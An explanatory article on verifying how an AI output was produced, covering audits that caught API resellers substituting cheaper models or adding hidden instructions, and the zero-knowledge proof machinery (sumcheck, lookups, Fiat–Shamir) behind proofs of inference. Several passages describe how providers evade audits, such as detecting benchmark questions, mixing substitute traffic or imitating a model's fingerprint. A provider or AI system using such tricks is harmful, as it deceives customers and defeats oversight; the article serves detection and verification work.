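# Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation of how an AI output was produced

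## What can a user not tell about how an AI answer was produced?

Verifiable AI is a field of computer science that develops ways to check how an AI system produced its output. Most people and firms use large language models by sending text to a provider's computers and getting text back. The provider picks the model, the settings and the exact input the model receives, and the user sees none of that. A *process claim* is a statement about these hidden steps, for example that a certain model, input, set of training data or procedure produced the output. Outsiders can test such claims by checking cryptographic proofs or signed reports from the processor that did the work, running the computation again, or looking for statistical traces in the text.

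A language model consists of *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and a procedure for combining them with an input. It reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In one *forward pass*, a computer uses the model to calculate a score for every token that could come next. The intermediate numbers in this calculation are the model's *activations*. Software then picks one of the scored tokens, adds it to the text and starts another pass. An answer of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 passes, but the user receives only the tokens.

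### A named model as a thing to buy

Suppose a customer buys access to Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, from a reseller because the reseller charges less. Her software sends requests and gets replies through an application programming interface (API). She names the model in her request, and the reply includes the same name in one of its fields. The text is fine, but a cheaper model could also have written it.

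Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, describe a reseller, or *relay*, that sits between a user and Anthropic. The relay decrypts the user's request and opens a second connection to a model it chooses. Even though both connections are encrypted, the relay can add instructions, swap the model or edit the reply.

Economists classify the attributes of a good by when the buyer can check them. A buyer can check a *search* attribute before purchase, like the price of a box of eggs, and an *experience* attribute through use, like the taste. She cannot check a *credence* attribute at either point. For example, she can't tell from an egg whether the hen was free-range, so she has to believe the label. For an AI service, the price per token is a search attribute, the speed of the replies is an experience attribute, and which model produced a particular answer is a credence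 attribute.

A customer who sends prompt x and receives text y may want to know whether it came from model M or a cheaper substitute S. If M(y | x) and S(y | x) are the probabilities that each model returns y to that prompt, reading y should multiply her odds of M against S by M(y | x) / S(y | x). When both models would very likely give the same answer, this ratio is near 1, so reading the answer tells her almost nothing about which model produced it.

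A model swap can be hard to notice on difficult questions too. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found signs that a service sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.93% and the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.61%. The gap is wider on competition mathematics, 3.33% against 14.44%, so a customer with mathematics problems had a better chance of noticing a swap.

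An auditor can multiply the ratios from many answers to get usable evidence. But the auditor needs genuine answers from M for comparison, and the verdict covers the service's traffic over some period, so the customer still cannot verify the single answer they relied on.

### What audits of AI services have found

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the customer's suspicion into a statistical test. They worked with Llama, a family of models whose weights the company Meta publishes, so they could generate genuine completions themselves and compare them with completions from commercial APIs. For any two completions of the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which both have the same token or character. The test statistic is

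D = mean k within the genuine sample + mean k within the API's sample − 2 × mean k between the two samples.

If both samples come from one distribution, D is close to zero. The auditor recomputes D on many pairs of genuine samples to learn how large it gets by chance, and rejects the API if its D is larger than nearly all of those values. In simulations with about ten completions per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of catching a known alteration. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (each one model at one provider's address) from nine providers. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and 11 endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's weights.

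A deviation is not yet a substitution. Providers often *quantise* a model, which means replacing its floating-point numbers with low-precision ones to save memory, and a wrongly implemented sampling setting also shifts the output. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Yet the published samples from it look like a less varied Llama, which fits altered settings at least as well as a different model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses the link.)

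*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that such tests are mostly unreliable when the provider is trying to pass them. Text classifiers that separate different models with about 98% accuracy fell to roughly 50%, no better than chance, when the substitute was a quantised copy of the same model. When only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy, the test from *Model Equality Testing* flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send just those to the real model. Log probabilities, the model's scores for each token, gave the strongest signal of any software method, but a provider can stop returning them, and the auditor needs a reference copy of the weights to check them against.

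Later audits have examined resellers. Zhang and colleagues searched the code behind research papers for *shadow APIs*, services that resell frontier models without documenting how they access them, often in countries where the developers do not sell. They found 17 such services, used in 187 papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these services with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that matches replies against a library of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. The tool was right 96% of the time on test endpoints whose model was known, so its error rate alone does not explain eleven mismatches.

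Four of the eleven mismatches, however, point to a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A nine-billion-parameter model should do far worse, so the tool may have named the wrong model, even if the endpoints did differ from the real GPT-5 in some way.

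Google's Gemini-2.5-flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% at Google to about 37% at the resellers. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers ran the real model but cut its reasoning budget to save money.

In the newest audit, which covers current models, Wu and colleagues bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays. They asked 25 questions per model five times each and compared the scores with those of the official APIs. They flagged seven of the ten cheap relays for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The worst relay got 41% of its Opus answers right, while the official API got all of them right. These results are only weak evidence that a low price is a warning sign, because the difference between the price groups has a p-value of 0.07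 and the relays were not a random sample. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and lost accuracy, but they tested only 24 endpoints from three sellers, which is too few to rule one out.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test on 35 pairs of relay and model 11 to 18 days later. They flagged nine pairs both times, five only the first time and two only the second. One relay that had passed the first time now gave some answers that placed Super Bowl LX in the future and others that got the same question right, as if some requests went to an older model.

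Such mixed traffic is hard to detect from the text alone. *KBF* (2026), which fingerprints a model using facts at the edge of what it remembers, caught all 155 substitutions in its trials and rejected none of 16 genuine endpoints. Wu and colleagues based their questions on the same idea. In simulation, they flagged every case in which GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, had replaced it completely, but only 4.0% of cases in which Luna answered a quarter of the requests. They also cite GhostPrint, a method for fine-tuning a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

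### The process claim in full

A useful claim has to rule out each of the faults that these audits turned up. Written in full, it reads:

> The model committed to as *c*, given input *x* under procedure *P*, returned *y*.

The value *c* fixes the weights, which rules out using Qwen in place of GPT-4o-mini. The input *x* is the complete input, including any instructions that a provider or relay adds before the user's words. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. Two relays reported 4,416 tokens for a question that the official API counted as 36. Either hidden instructions or inflated token counts would explain the surplus. Hidden instructions can matter a good deal. In an early pilot, Opus went from 6 to 20 correct answers out of 40 when the auditors removed an instruction about refusals, though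 they did not isolate the cause.

*P* covers everything else about the run, including the numerical precision, the rule and random seed used to pick each token, and any cap on reasoning. If the conjecture about Gemini-2.5-flash is right, the weights were genuine but *P* was not what customers had paid for. *y* is the text as it reaches the user, so an edit along the way makes the claim false. In a blog post on verifiable inference, Kind makes a similar division into input, parameter, model and output integrity.

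Developers of leading models keep their weights secret, so the value *c* is a *commitment* to the weights, built using a *hash function*. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically of 256 bits, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. To commit to the weights, the developer publishes a short value computed from them. This value does not reveal the weights, but it binds the developer to them because other weights would not match it. The developer can later *open* the commitment at chosen positions, revealing the data there and proving that it agrees with the published value (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

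A *Merkle tree* lets the developer open part of a commitment with little data. The developer cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each one, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. This value, called the root, is the commitment. To show that a block belongs to it, the developer supplies the block and one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, and anyone can recompute the root and check that it matches the commitment. For a model in 2²⁰ blocks, about a million, that takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

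The *prover* makes a claim and supplies the evidence, and the *verifier* checks it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) want to link a model's benchmark scores to its later use. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, they have the prover supply the input x, the output f(x), a proof π, and the hash H(W) of the weights W. If a developer proves a score for weights with hash H(W), and an answer months later comes with a proof for the same H(W), then the same model produced both the score and the answer.

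This works even if the relay is dishonest. The relay does not hold the weights of Claude Opus 5, so it cannot make such a proof itself and can only pass on Anthropic's. The customer compares the x and y in the proof with what she sent and received. The proof does not show that the value *c* belongs to the product sold as Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic has to state that it does.

### Why names, signatures and logs fall short

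The endpoint writes the model name that it returns with an answer, so the name can be wrong. In an audit by Wu and colleagues, one relay returned two different names for the same requested model. A model's own answer about its identity is also unreliable. Cai and colleagues told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that each was Meta's LLaMA, and the models generally repeated the claim.

A provider's digital signature is better evidence. It lets anyone check that the holder of a certain key vouched for this output and that nobody has changed it since. This would help a lot against a dishonest relay, which cannot sign as Anthropic. But users still have to take the provider's word for how the output was produced. The blog post *verifiable ai inference* (vrypan, 2026) points this out and adds that the provider's word is enough for many applications, as it is when people install software signed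 by its publisher. However, a provider can also sign the output of a quantised model that it serves without telling users.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic has committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights. This would improve on an ordinary signature only to the extent that something prevents the key from being used to sign output from other weights.

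Server logs are weaker still, because the provider writes them and can do so after the fact. Publishing a hash of each day's log would expose later edits but not entries that were false from the start. Billing records have the same problem. At the six relays where Wu and colleagues could read account balances, the charges matched the reported token counts to the cent, even at one relay that reported thousands of unexplained input tokens. The customer still cannot tell whether any computer processed those tokens.

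### Four kinds of evidence

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover show mathematically that it carried out a stated computation correctly, without revealing anything else about private inputs such as the model's weights. In hardware attestation, the model runs inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor meant to keep out even the machine's operator, and the chip signs a report of the software it loaded.

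Re-execution means running the computation again and comparing the results. The comparison needs some tolerance or special software, because the same model gives slightly different numbers on different machines. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial APIs with random choice switched off, and the outputs never exactly matched a local run. Some methods compare activations instead of text. Statistical tests, such as those in the audits, need no cooperation from the provider.

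Xia and colleagues compare the assumptions behind these routes. The table sets out what each one asks of the verifier.

| Evidence | What the verifier checks | Whom or what the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A proof that the weights behind *c* turn *x* into *y* under *P* | The cryptographic assumptions, and the software that translates the model into a provable statement |
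| Hardware attestation | A signed report of the software that the chip loaded | The chip maker, the design of the TEE, and the loaded software itself |
| Re-execution | A second run of the same computation | At least one honest party among those who run it, unless the verifier has the weights and runs it alone |
| Statistical test | Whether many answers resemble genuine ones | The source of the genuine answers, and the provider's failure to recognise the test |

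## How can a proof show that a particular model gave a particular answer?

To prove how it produced an answer without showing its model, a provider first turns its claim into a statement about numbers: there are weights W that match the commitment *c*, and the model with those weights turns the input x into the output y. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write the core of this statement as f(x; W) − y = 0. The customer knows x and y. Only the provider has the *witness*, which consists of the weights and all the numbers calculated on the way to y.

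*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines three properties that a zero-knowledge proof system needs. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of any true statement. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible probability of convincing an honest verifier of a false one. *Zero-knowledge* means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. For AI services, checking the proof must also take much less computation than running the model, since a customer who could run the model herself would not need the provider.

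In outline, a proof of inference goes like this:

1. The developer commits to the weights and publishes the value *c*.
2. It rewrites the model as integer arithmetic over a finite field.
3. The provider runs the integer model on x, gets y and keeps every intermediate value.
4. It proves that each layer's output follows from that layer's input and weights.
5. It opens the commitment at the few points that these proofs call for.
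6. The customer checks everything against *c*, x and y, and rejects the answer if any check fails.

The weights behind *c* have to be the integer ones, so in practice the developer does the rounding before it commits.

### Turning a model into exact arithmetic

Computers run language models on floating-point numbers and round after almost every step. Rounding is awkward to write as an equation, so proof systems work in a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by anything except zero are exact. The simplest kind consists of the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and each result is reduced to its remainder after dividing by p. With p = 13, for example, 5 + 11 = 3, and 12 stands for −1. Since 5 × 8 = 1, dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 8.

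To move a model into a field, the developer multiplies each weight by a fixed scale, say 256, and rounds the result to an integer, so a weight of 0.7312 becomes 187. The product of two such numbers has been scaled twice, so the provider has to divide it by 256 and round down. Division in the field does not round, so the provider instead supplies a quotient u and a remainder r for the product v, and proves that v = 256u + r and that r lies between 0 and 255. For 187 × 187 = 34,969, u is 136 and r is 153.

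Square roots, which models need when they normalise activations, work in a similar way. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) describes a system in which the provider supplies an integer s as the square root of m. The proof has to show only that s² ≤ m < (s + 1)², not how the provider found s.

The field must also be large enough. With p = 13, the values 1 and 14 are the same number, so a provider could substitute one for the other. The developer has to pick a p larger than any value the model can reach, or prove that the values stay within range. According to Xia and colleagues, systems that use elliptic curves have field elements of about 256 bits, while some recent systems use 31 to 64 bits.

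Yunxiao Wang converted DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, into 32-bit and 64-bit integers. The files grew from 680 GB to 2.5 TB, and he had to approximate some extreme values, less than 0.01% of the weights. He timed proofs for single components, such as softmax and the embedding of input tokens, but not for a complete answer from the model.

### Checking a matrix product with one random vector

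Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, but checking a product takes far fewer. Rūsiņš Freivalds published the standard test in 1977. To check whether C = AB, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr.

Here is an example with p = 13. A semicolon separates the rows of each matrix.

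A = [2 3; 1 4]  B = [5 1; 2 6]  C = [3 7; 0 12]

The ordinary product of A and B is [16 20; 13 25], which gives C after taking remainders. Suppose the verifier draws r = (4, 7). She computes

Br = (27, 50) = (1, 11)

A(Br) = (35, 45) = (9, 6)

Cr = (61, 84) = (9, 6)

The results agree, so she accepts. Suppose the provider instead sends C′ = [3 7; 0 11], with one wrong entry. Then C′r = (61, 77) = (9, 12), which differs from (9, 6), so she rejects it.

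C′ would have passed the check only if the second entry of r had been 0, which is true of 13 of the 169 possible vectors, or 1 in 13. Any other false product would also pass with a probability of at most 1 in 13, because at least one row of its difference from C contains a non-zero number, and that row's product with a random r is zero with probability exactly 1/p, here 1/13. Using two independent vectors reduces the chance to 1 in 169, and using a single vector in a field of about 2¹²⁸ elements reduces it to about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

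The test needs three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications for n × n matrices. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million, compared with 69 billion for computing the full matrix product.

The provider must not know r before it fixes its answer. If it knew that the verifier would use (4, 7), it could send [3 7; 7 8]. The second row gives 7 × 4 + 8 × 7 = 84 = 6, the same as the true row, so the false product would pass. Every method in the rest of this section also depends on the prover committing before it sees the random question.

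### Sumcheck

The customer can't use Freivalds' test directly, because she would have to see all three matrices, and the provider keeps the weights secret. The *sumcheck protocol* requires her to see far less. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a large sum, and each entry of a matrix product is such a sum.

Take a single entry, computed from four activations a = (1, 2, 3, 4) and four weights w = (2, 3, 1, 2). The sum of products is 2 + 6 + 3 + 8 = 19, or 6 modulo 13. Number the four positions in binary as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Two short formulas then reproduce the lists:

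a(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂

w(x₁, x₂) = 2 − x₁ + x₂

Each formula is the *multilinear extension* of its list, the only polynomial that matches the list at those four positions and has no variable raised above the first power. The formulas also have values at points outside the list, such as (5, 4), which sumcheck uses. Let g be the product of the two formulas. The provider claims that g adds up to 6 over the four positions.

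In round 1, the provider sums over x₂ only, leaving x₁ as the variable X, and sends the result, s₁(X) = 8 + 7X − 4X². The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 8 + 11 = 19 = 6. She then draws a random number, say 5, and computes s₁(5) = −57 = 8. The provider now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 8, a sum with half as many terms.

In round 2, the prover sends s₂(X) = g(5, X) = 6 + 8X + X². The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 6 + 15 = 21 = 8, draws another random number, say 4, and computes s₂(4) = 54 = 2. No sum remains, so she only needs to check that this equals g(5, 4), the product of a(5, 4) = 15 = 2 and w(5, 4) = 1, which is also 2.

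A provider that claims 7 instead of 6 has to send a false polynomial in round 1, such as 8 + 8X − 4X², because the true one adds up to 6. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two points, so they almost always differ at a random number. Here the false polynomial gives 0 at X = 5, where the true one gives 8. The provider now has a false claim about the smaller sum, so it has to lie again in round 2, and so on until a final value contradicts it.

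In general, for a sum with v variables and a polynomial of degree at most d in each,

chance that a false sum passes ≤ v × d / |F|,

where v is also the number of rounds and |F| is the number of elements in the field. In the example the bound is 2 × 2 / 13, or 31%, which is useless. For a sum of 4,096 products in a field of 2¹²⁸ elements it is 12 × 2 / 2¹²⁸, or about 7 × 10⁻³⁸. Systems with small fields draw their random numbers from a larger field built on top of the small one.

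A matrix product with millions of entries does not need millions of sumchecks. The verifier picks one random point (u, v) and asks for the value there of C's multilinear extension. This value is again a sum of products,

C(u, v) = Σₖ A(u, k) × B(k, v),

and a matrix with even one wrong entry has a different extension, which disagrees with the true one at nearly every point. One sumcheck therefore covers the whole matrix. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, use this method for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The prover's work grows in proportion to the number of terms, while the verifier's grows only with the number of rounds.

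Yunxiao Wang compresses the matrices differently, by treating the entries of the output as the coefficients of one polynomial in z. He evaluates the polynomial at a random z and checks the result against a combination of the input's columns and the weights' rows. For an a × n matrix times an n × b matrix, this reduces the number of equations to prove from about a·n·b to about a·n + n·b.

### From one layer to the whole model

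At the end of sumcheck, the verifier must check single values, such as a(5, 4). If a is the output of an earlier layer, she cannot compute that value, but she can treat it as a new claim and run another sumcheck on the layer that produced a. This is the idea behind *GKR*, a protocol named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

A network with two matrices computes h = W₁x and then y = W₂h. The verifier has y, so she picks a random point and computes the value of y's extension there. A sumcheck turns the claim about y into one claim about W₂ and one about h, each at a single random point. A second sumcheck turns the claim about h into one about W₁ and one about x. She can check the claim about x herself because she sent x. Only the two claims about the weights remain, and the provider never has to send h.

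The general protocol handles any calculation that consists of layers of additions and multiplications. If Vᵢ(z) is the value at position z in layer i, counting back from the output, then

Vᵢ(z) = Σ over b, c of [ add(z, b, c) × (Vᵢ₊₁(b) + Vᵢ₊₁(c)) + mul(z, b, c) × Vᵢ₊₁(b) × Vᵢ₊₁(c) ].

Here add(z, b, c) is 1 if position z holds the sum of positions b and c in the layer before it, and 0 otherwise, and mul does the same for products. A sumcheck on this formula leaves two claims about layer i + 1, one at b and one at c. The verifier uses another random number to merge them into one claim, because otherwise the number of claims would double at every layer. The chances of error add up over the layers, but each is so small in a large field that the total stays small even over hundreds of layers.

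Some systems prove the layers separately and then link the proofs. In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the provider commits to the activations between consecutive layers. Each layer's proof refers to the commitment *c* for the weights, a commitment for the layer's input and another for its output. The verifier checks every proof and confirms that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. For 32 layers, a false answer passes with a probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. Different machines can prove different layers at once, and none needs to hold the whole calculation.

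Zhaohui Wang also proposes that auditors with little time check only the layers where errors would change the output most. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, checking half the layers, chosen this way, covered 64.7% of the total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for layers picked at random. But a provider that learns which layers an auditor skips can cheat in those, so the bound of 3 × 10⁻³⁷ applies only to a full check.

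In ZK-DeepSeek, Yunxiao Wang's converted model, the prover cuts a large matrix into segments and proves each one. It then merges two of these proofs by producing a new proof that it has verified both. Repeating this step combines all the proofs into one, whose size does not depend on how many layers the model has.

### Opening the weights at a random point

The verifier still has to check the claims about weights. In the sumcheck example, she needed w(5, 4), which is a weighted sum of all four weights: 12 × 2 + 10 × 3 + 11 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 79 = 1 (mod 13). The multipliers 12, 10, 11 and 7 depend only on the point (5, 4). Opening a block of a Merkle tree would not give her w(5, 4), because it is not one of the four weights.

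A *polynomial commitment* lets the prover reveal the value of such a formula at any point and prove that this value fits the committed data. Sun and colleagues describe it as four procedures, which in turn generate public parameters, make the commitment, compute a value along with its proof, and check that proof. Like a commitment made from hashes, the published commitment has to bind the developer to the weights without revealing them.

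The developer commits to the weights using a scheme named Hyrax, which arranges them in a square and commits to each row as a point on an elliptic curve. The sum of the commitments to two rows is a commitment to the sum of the rows. The verifier can therefore combine the row commitments into a commitment to a weighted sum of the rows without seeing the rows themselves, and the prover finishes with a short proof about that combined row. For a matrix of 16.8 million weights, the verifier handles roughly 4,096 row commitments.

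Other systems encode the data with an error-correcting code, build a Merkle tree over the result and open it at random positions. Xia and colleagues note that these schemes avoid elliptic curves and would plausibly withstand quantum computers. A large quantum computer could break NanoZK's commitments by solving the problem they depend on.

### Tables for softmax and other non-linear steps

Sumcheck works well for additions and multiplications, but models also contain steps such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A polynomial that matches an arbitrary function on 65,536 inputs can need a degree as high as 65,535. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) points out that when a system expresses these steps as arithmetic, they often take more computation than any other part of the proof.

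*Lookup arguments* avoid the arithmetic. Both sides agree on a public table of allowed inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears there. Suppose the table holds the numbers 1, 2 and 5, and the prover's secret list is 2, 5, 2. It counts how often it used each table entry, which gives 0, 2 and 1. Then, for every X where the fractions exist,

1/(X+2) + 1/(X+5) + 1/(X+2) = 0/(X+1) + 2/(X+2) + 1/(X+5).

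If the list contained a 4, the left side would have a term 1/(X+4), which no choice of counts on the right could produce. The prover commits to its list and its counts, and the verifier then tests the equation at one random X. To check a function, the prover first uses a random multiplier to combine each input and its output into one number. The same method checks that remainders are in range, using a table of the integers from 0 to 255.

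Sun and colleagues rewrote this test as sums so that graphics processors could handle many entries in parallel. *VeriLoRA* (2025) extends it from inference to the gradients computed in fine-tuning.

Softmax is harder to put into a table. It turns a row of scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1, by dividing each eᶻ by the sum of all of them. Every output depends on the whole row, and a row of 2,048 scores with 16 bits each can take 2³²⁷⁶⁸ different values. Sun and colleagues found a way around this for the *attention* layers, in which a model weighs earlier tokens against each other:

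1. The prover subtracts a number ẑ from every score in the row, chosen so that the exponentials of the results add up to 1. No division is then necessary.
2. It splits each result into digits. Since the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, each digit can have its own small table. Three tables of 256 entries do the work of one table with 16.8 million.
3. It proves that the outputs in each row add up to 1, allowing for rounding. Only the right ẑ achieves this, so the prover does not have to show how it calculated ẑ.

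ZK-DeepSeek instead rewrites eᶻ as a power of 2. The whole part of the exponent then becomes a shift of binary digits, so a table has to cover only the fractional part. For z = −3, the exponent is −4.328. The table gives 2⁻⁰·³²⁸ ≈ 0.797, and a shift by four places divides this by 16, giving 0.0498, which is e⁻³ to three significant digits.

Tables introduce errors because they have a limited number of entries. Zhaohui Wang measured a mean relative error of 0.026% for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, using tables with 65,536 entries per function. The tables changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 10⁻⁴ across three small models and two collections of text. These are averages, so they do not guarantee that any particular answer stays the same. A proof shows only that the provider used the agreed table, so somebody has to check that the table holds the right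 values.

### From questions and answers to a file

So far, the verifier has had to be present to draw random numbers. A recording of the exchange would not convince anyone else, because the two parties could have agreed on the numbers beforehand, and a provider that knows them in advance can forge a proof, as the provider that knew r could forge a matrix product. A customer who buys through a relay, or an auditor who arrives a year later, needs a proof they can check without having taken part in the exchange.

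The *Fiat–Shamir method* replaces each random number with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. In the sumcheck example, the prover hashes *c*, x, y and the polynomial s₁ to get the first number, then hashes these together with s₂ to get the second. The prover cannot choose s₁ to suit the number, because any change to s₁ changes the number. The prover writes its messages into a file, and anyone can recompute the hashes and repeat the checks.

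The prover can still try many versions of a false message, hoping that one hashes to a lucky number. In a field with 13 elements, it would soon succeed. If each attempt has a chance of 24 in 2¹²⁸, even 2⁶⁰ attempts have only about an 8 × 10⁻²⁰ chance of success. The security argument treats the hash function's outputs as truly random. Some systems have been broken because their designers left part of the statement out of the hash.

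A *zkSNARK* (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no live exchange. "Argument" means that soundness holds against provers with limited computing power, and "of knowledge" means that the prover must have the weights. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof of this kind for GPT-2. For larger models, the proofs in *zkLLM* are smaller than 200 kB and take one to three seconds to check, but up to 15 minutes to generate.

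### What the verifier learns

Suppose a customer receives a valid proof. She then knows, up to the chance of error and the cryptographic assumptions, that the provider had weights matching *c* and that the agreed integer calculation with those weights turns x into y. Who can see what depends partly on the system, but the usual arrangement is this:

| | Provider | Customer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
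| Weights | Sees them | Sees only *c* | Sees only *c* |
| Activations | Sees them | Sees at most commitments | Sees at most commitments |
| Architecture, rounding rules and lookup tables | Sees them | Usually sees them | Usually sees them |
| Prompt x | Sees it | Sees it | Sees it, or only a commitment |
| Answer y | Sees it | Sees it | Sees it |

Sumcheck alone does not keep the weights secret. In the example, the verifier learned that w(5, 4) = 1, which is one equation about four unknown weights. After enough proofs with different random points, she could solve for all four. Zero-knowledge versions of the protocol therefore add random terms to the prover's polynomials and keep the final values inside commitments, which let the verifier check how the values relate without seeing them. Sun and colleagues describe the extra work as negligible.

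Cryptographers test for this property with a *simulator*, a program that produces transcripts without having the weights. If nobody can feasibly tell its transcripts from real ones, the real ones contain no usable information about the weights. This guarantee covers only the proof. The answers still carry some information about the model, and a competitor can train an imitation on them whether or not they come with proofs.

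The architecture is usually public because the verifier has to know which calculation she is checking. The statement being proved includes the number of layers, their widths and the order of operations. Sun and colleagues assume that the developer has described these in a technical report. This assumption fits open models better than closed models sold through APIs, whose developers often publish little about their structure. To offer such proofs, these developers would have to disclose more or find a way to prove a calculation whose structure the verifier does not know.

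The provider has to read the prompt to run the model. In NanoZK, the customer and provider can hide the prompt from an outside auditor, who sees only a commitment to it. Zhaohui Wang's argument that this works assumes that prompts are hard to guess, which a one-word prompt might not be.

### Rounded weights and random tokens

The proof covers the integer model, which can differ from the model the customer thinks she is using. If a provider answers requests with the floating-point version and proves the integer version, the two may give different answers. When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token then follows from a different text. In that case, the provider cannot make a valid proof for the answer it sent, because the integer model did not produce it.

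The simplest remedy is to serve the integer model. Its arithmetic is exact, so it gives the same result on every machine, which floating-point models often don't. The developer should then publish benchmark scores for that version, since the original model's scores may not apply to it. Customers worried about secret quantisation would still get a quantised model, but the developer would have named and tested it.

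The proof must also cover the step from scores to tokens. NanoZK proves the list of scores from one forward pass, so choosing a token and repeating the pass fall outside that proof. Once the whole answer exists, a single pass over the prompt and the answer gives the scores at every position, so a 500-token answer doesn't require proving 500 passes one after another. Xia and colleagues report that recent systems prove complete sequences at once.

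At *temperature* zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. The prover can show this by proving that no other score is larger. Some services pick from only the k highest scores, and ZK-DeepSeek includes a proof of sorting for these. The prover shows that each number in the sorted list is at least as large as the one before it, and that the sorted and unsorted lists contain the same numbers. To show that the numbers are the same, the prover multiplies together the differences between a random number z and each number in a list, then compares the products for the two lists.

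At higher temperatures, the software divides the scores by the temperature, applies softmax and uses a random number to choose a token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the first token if it is below 0.70, the second if it is between 0.70 and 0.95, and the third if it is higher. A provider that controls the number can set it to 0.97 and get the third token every time. The proof would still be valid, because the model did assign those probabilities and 0.97 does lead to that token. A provider that chose the number at each step could steer the answer towards almost any text to which the model gives some probability.

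To prevent this, the procedure *P* has to specify where the random numbers come from. The provider could commit to a secret seed before it sees the request, and the customer could add her own random value. A hash of the two values and the token's position would give the random number used to pick each token, and the proof would show that the provider used it. Neither side could steer the result alone. Without such a rule, a proof at non-zero temperature establishes only that the model could have given the answer.

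## What does it cost to prove the answers of large models?

Proving an answer takes far more computation than producing it. FlashProve is a research prototype that Anthropic and several partners released on 2 November 2026. It takes about 70 to 95 times as long on a graphics processor (GPU) as ordinary software takes to process the same prompt, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. With this overhead, a provider could prove a small sample of its answers. But FlashProve handles only short texts, and it proves an integer version of the model, which often gives different answers from the usual one.

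### Why proofs take so much work

Xia and colleagues name four sources of overhead: finite-field arithmetic, the large number of intermediate values, the commitments to those values, and data movement.

AI chips get their speed from circuits that multiply matrices of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A proof needs exact field arithmetic, often on much larger numbers. A GPU that works on 32-bit integers has to split each 256-bit number in an elliptic-curve system into eight pieces, so multiplying two such numbers by the schoolbook method takes 64 smaller multiplications, plus the work of reducing the result. Until very recently, provers did not use the GPU's fast matrix circuits.

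In ordinary inference, a computer can discard most activations as soon as the next layer has used them. A prover has to account for all of them and for every table lookup. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives figures for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion weights. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the prover must commit to about 600 billion numbers, or about 18 for every weight. At four bytes each, they would take up 2.4 TB, while the GPU in Solberg's tests has 96 GB of memory.

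The prover has to process every one of these numbers to commit to them. Xia and colleagues cite a test in which a high-end server processor took 463 seconds to commit to a single polynomial with 268 million coefficients, only 1.1 GB of data, and prove a value of it.

The data does not fit on the GPU, so the prover must either move it to the host computer's memory and back or recompute it. Solberg's system, Sable, mostly recomputes it, working through the model one layer at a time and never holding more than one layer's witness.

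### Where the time and memory go

Xia and colleagues also timed several provers, mostly on the A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. The slowest part of proving depended on the system and the length of the input.

| What the prover proved | Largest shares of proving time |
|---|---|
| zkLLM, one layer of LLaMA-2 7B, 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments 36%, generating the witness 32% |
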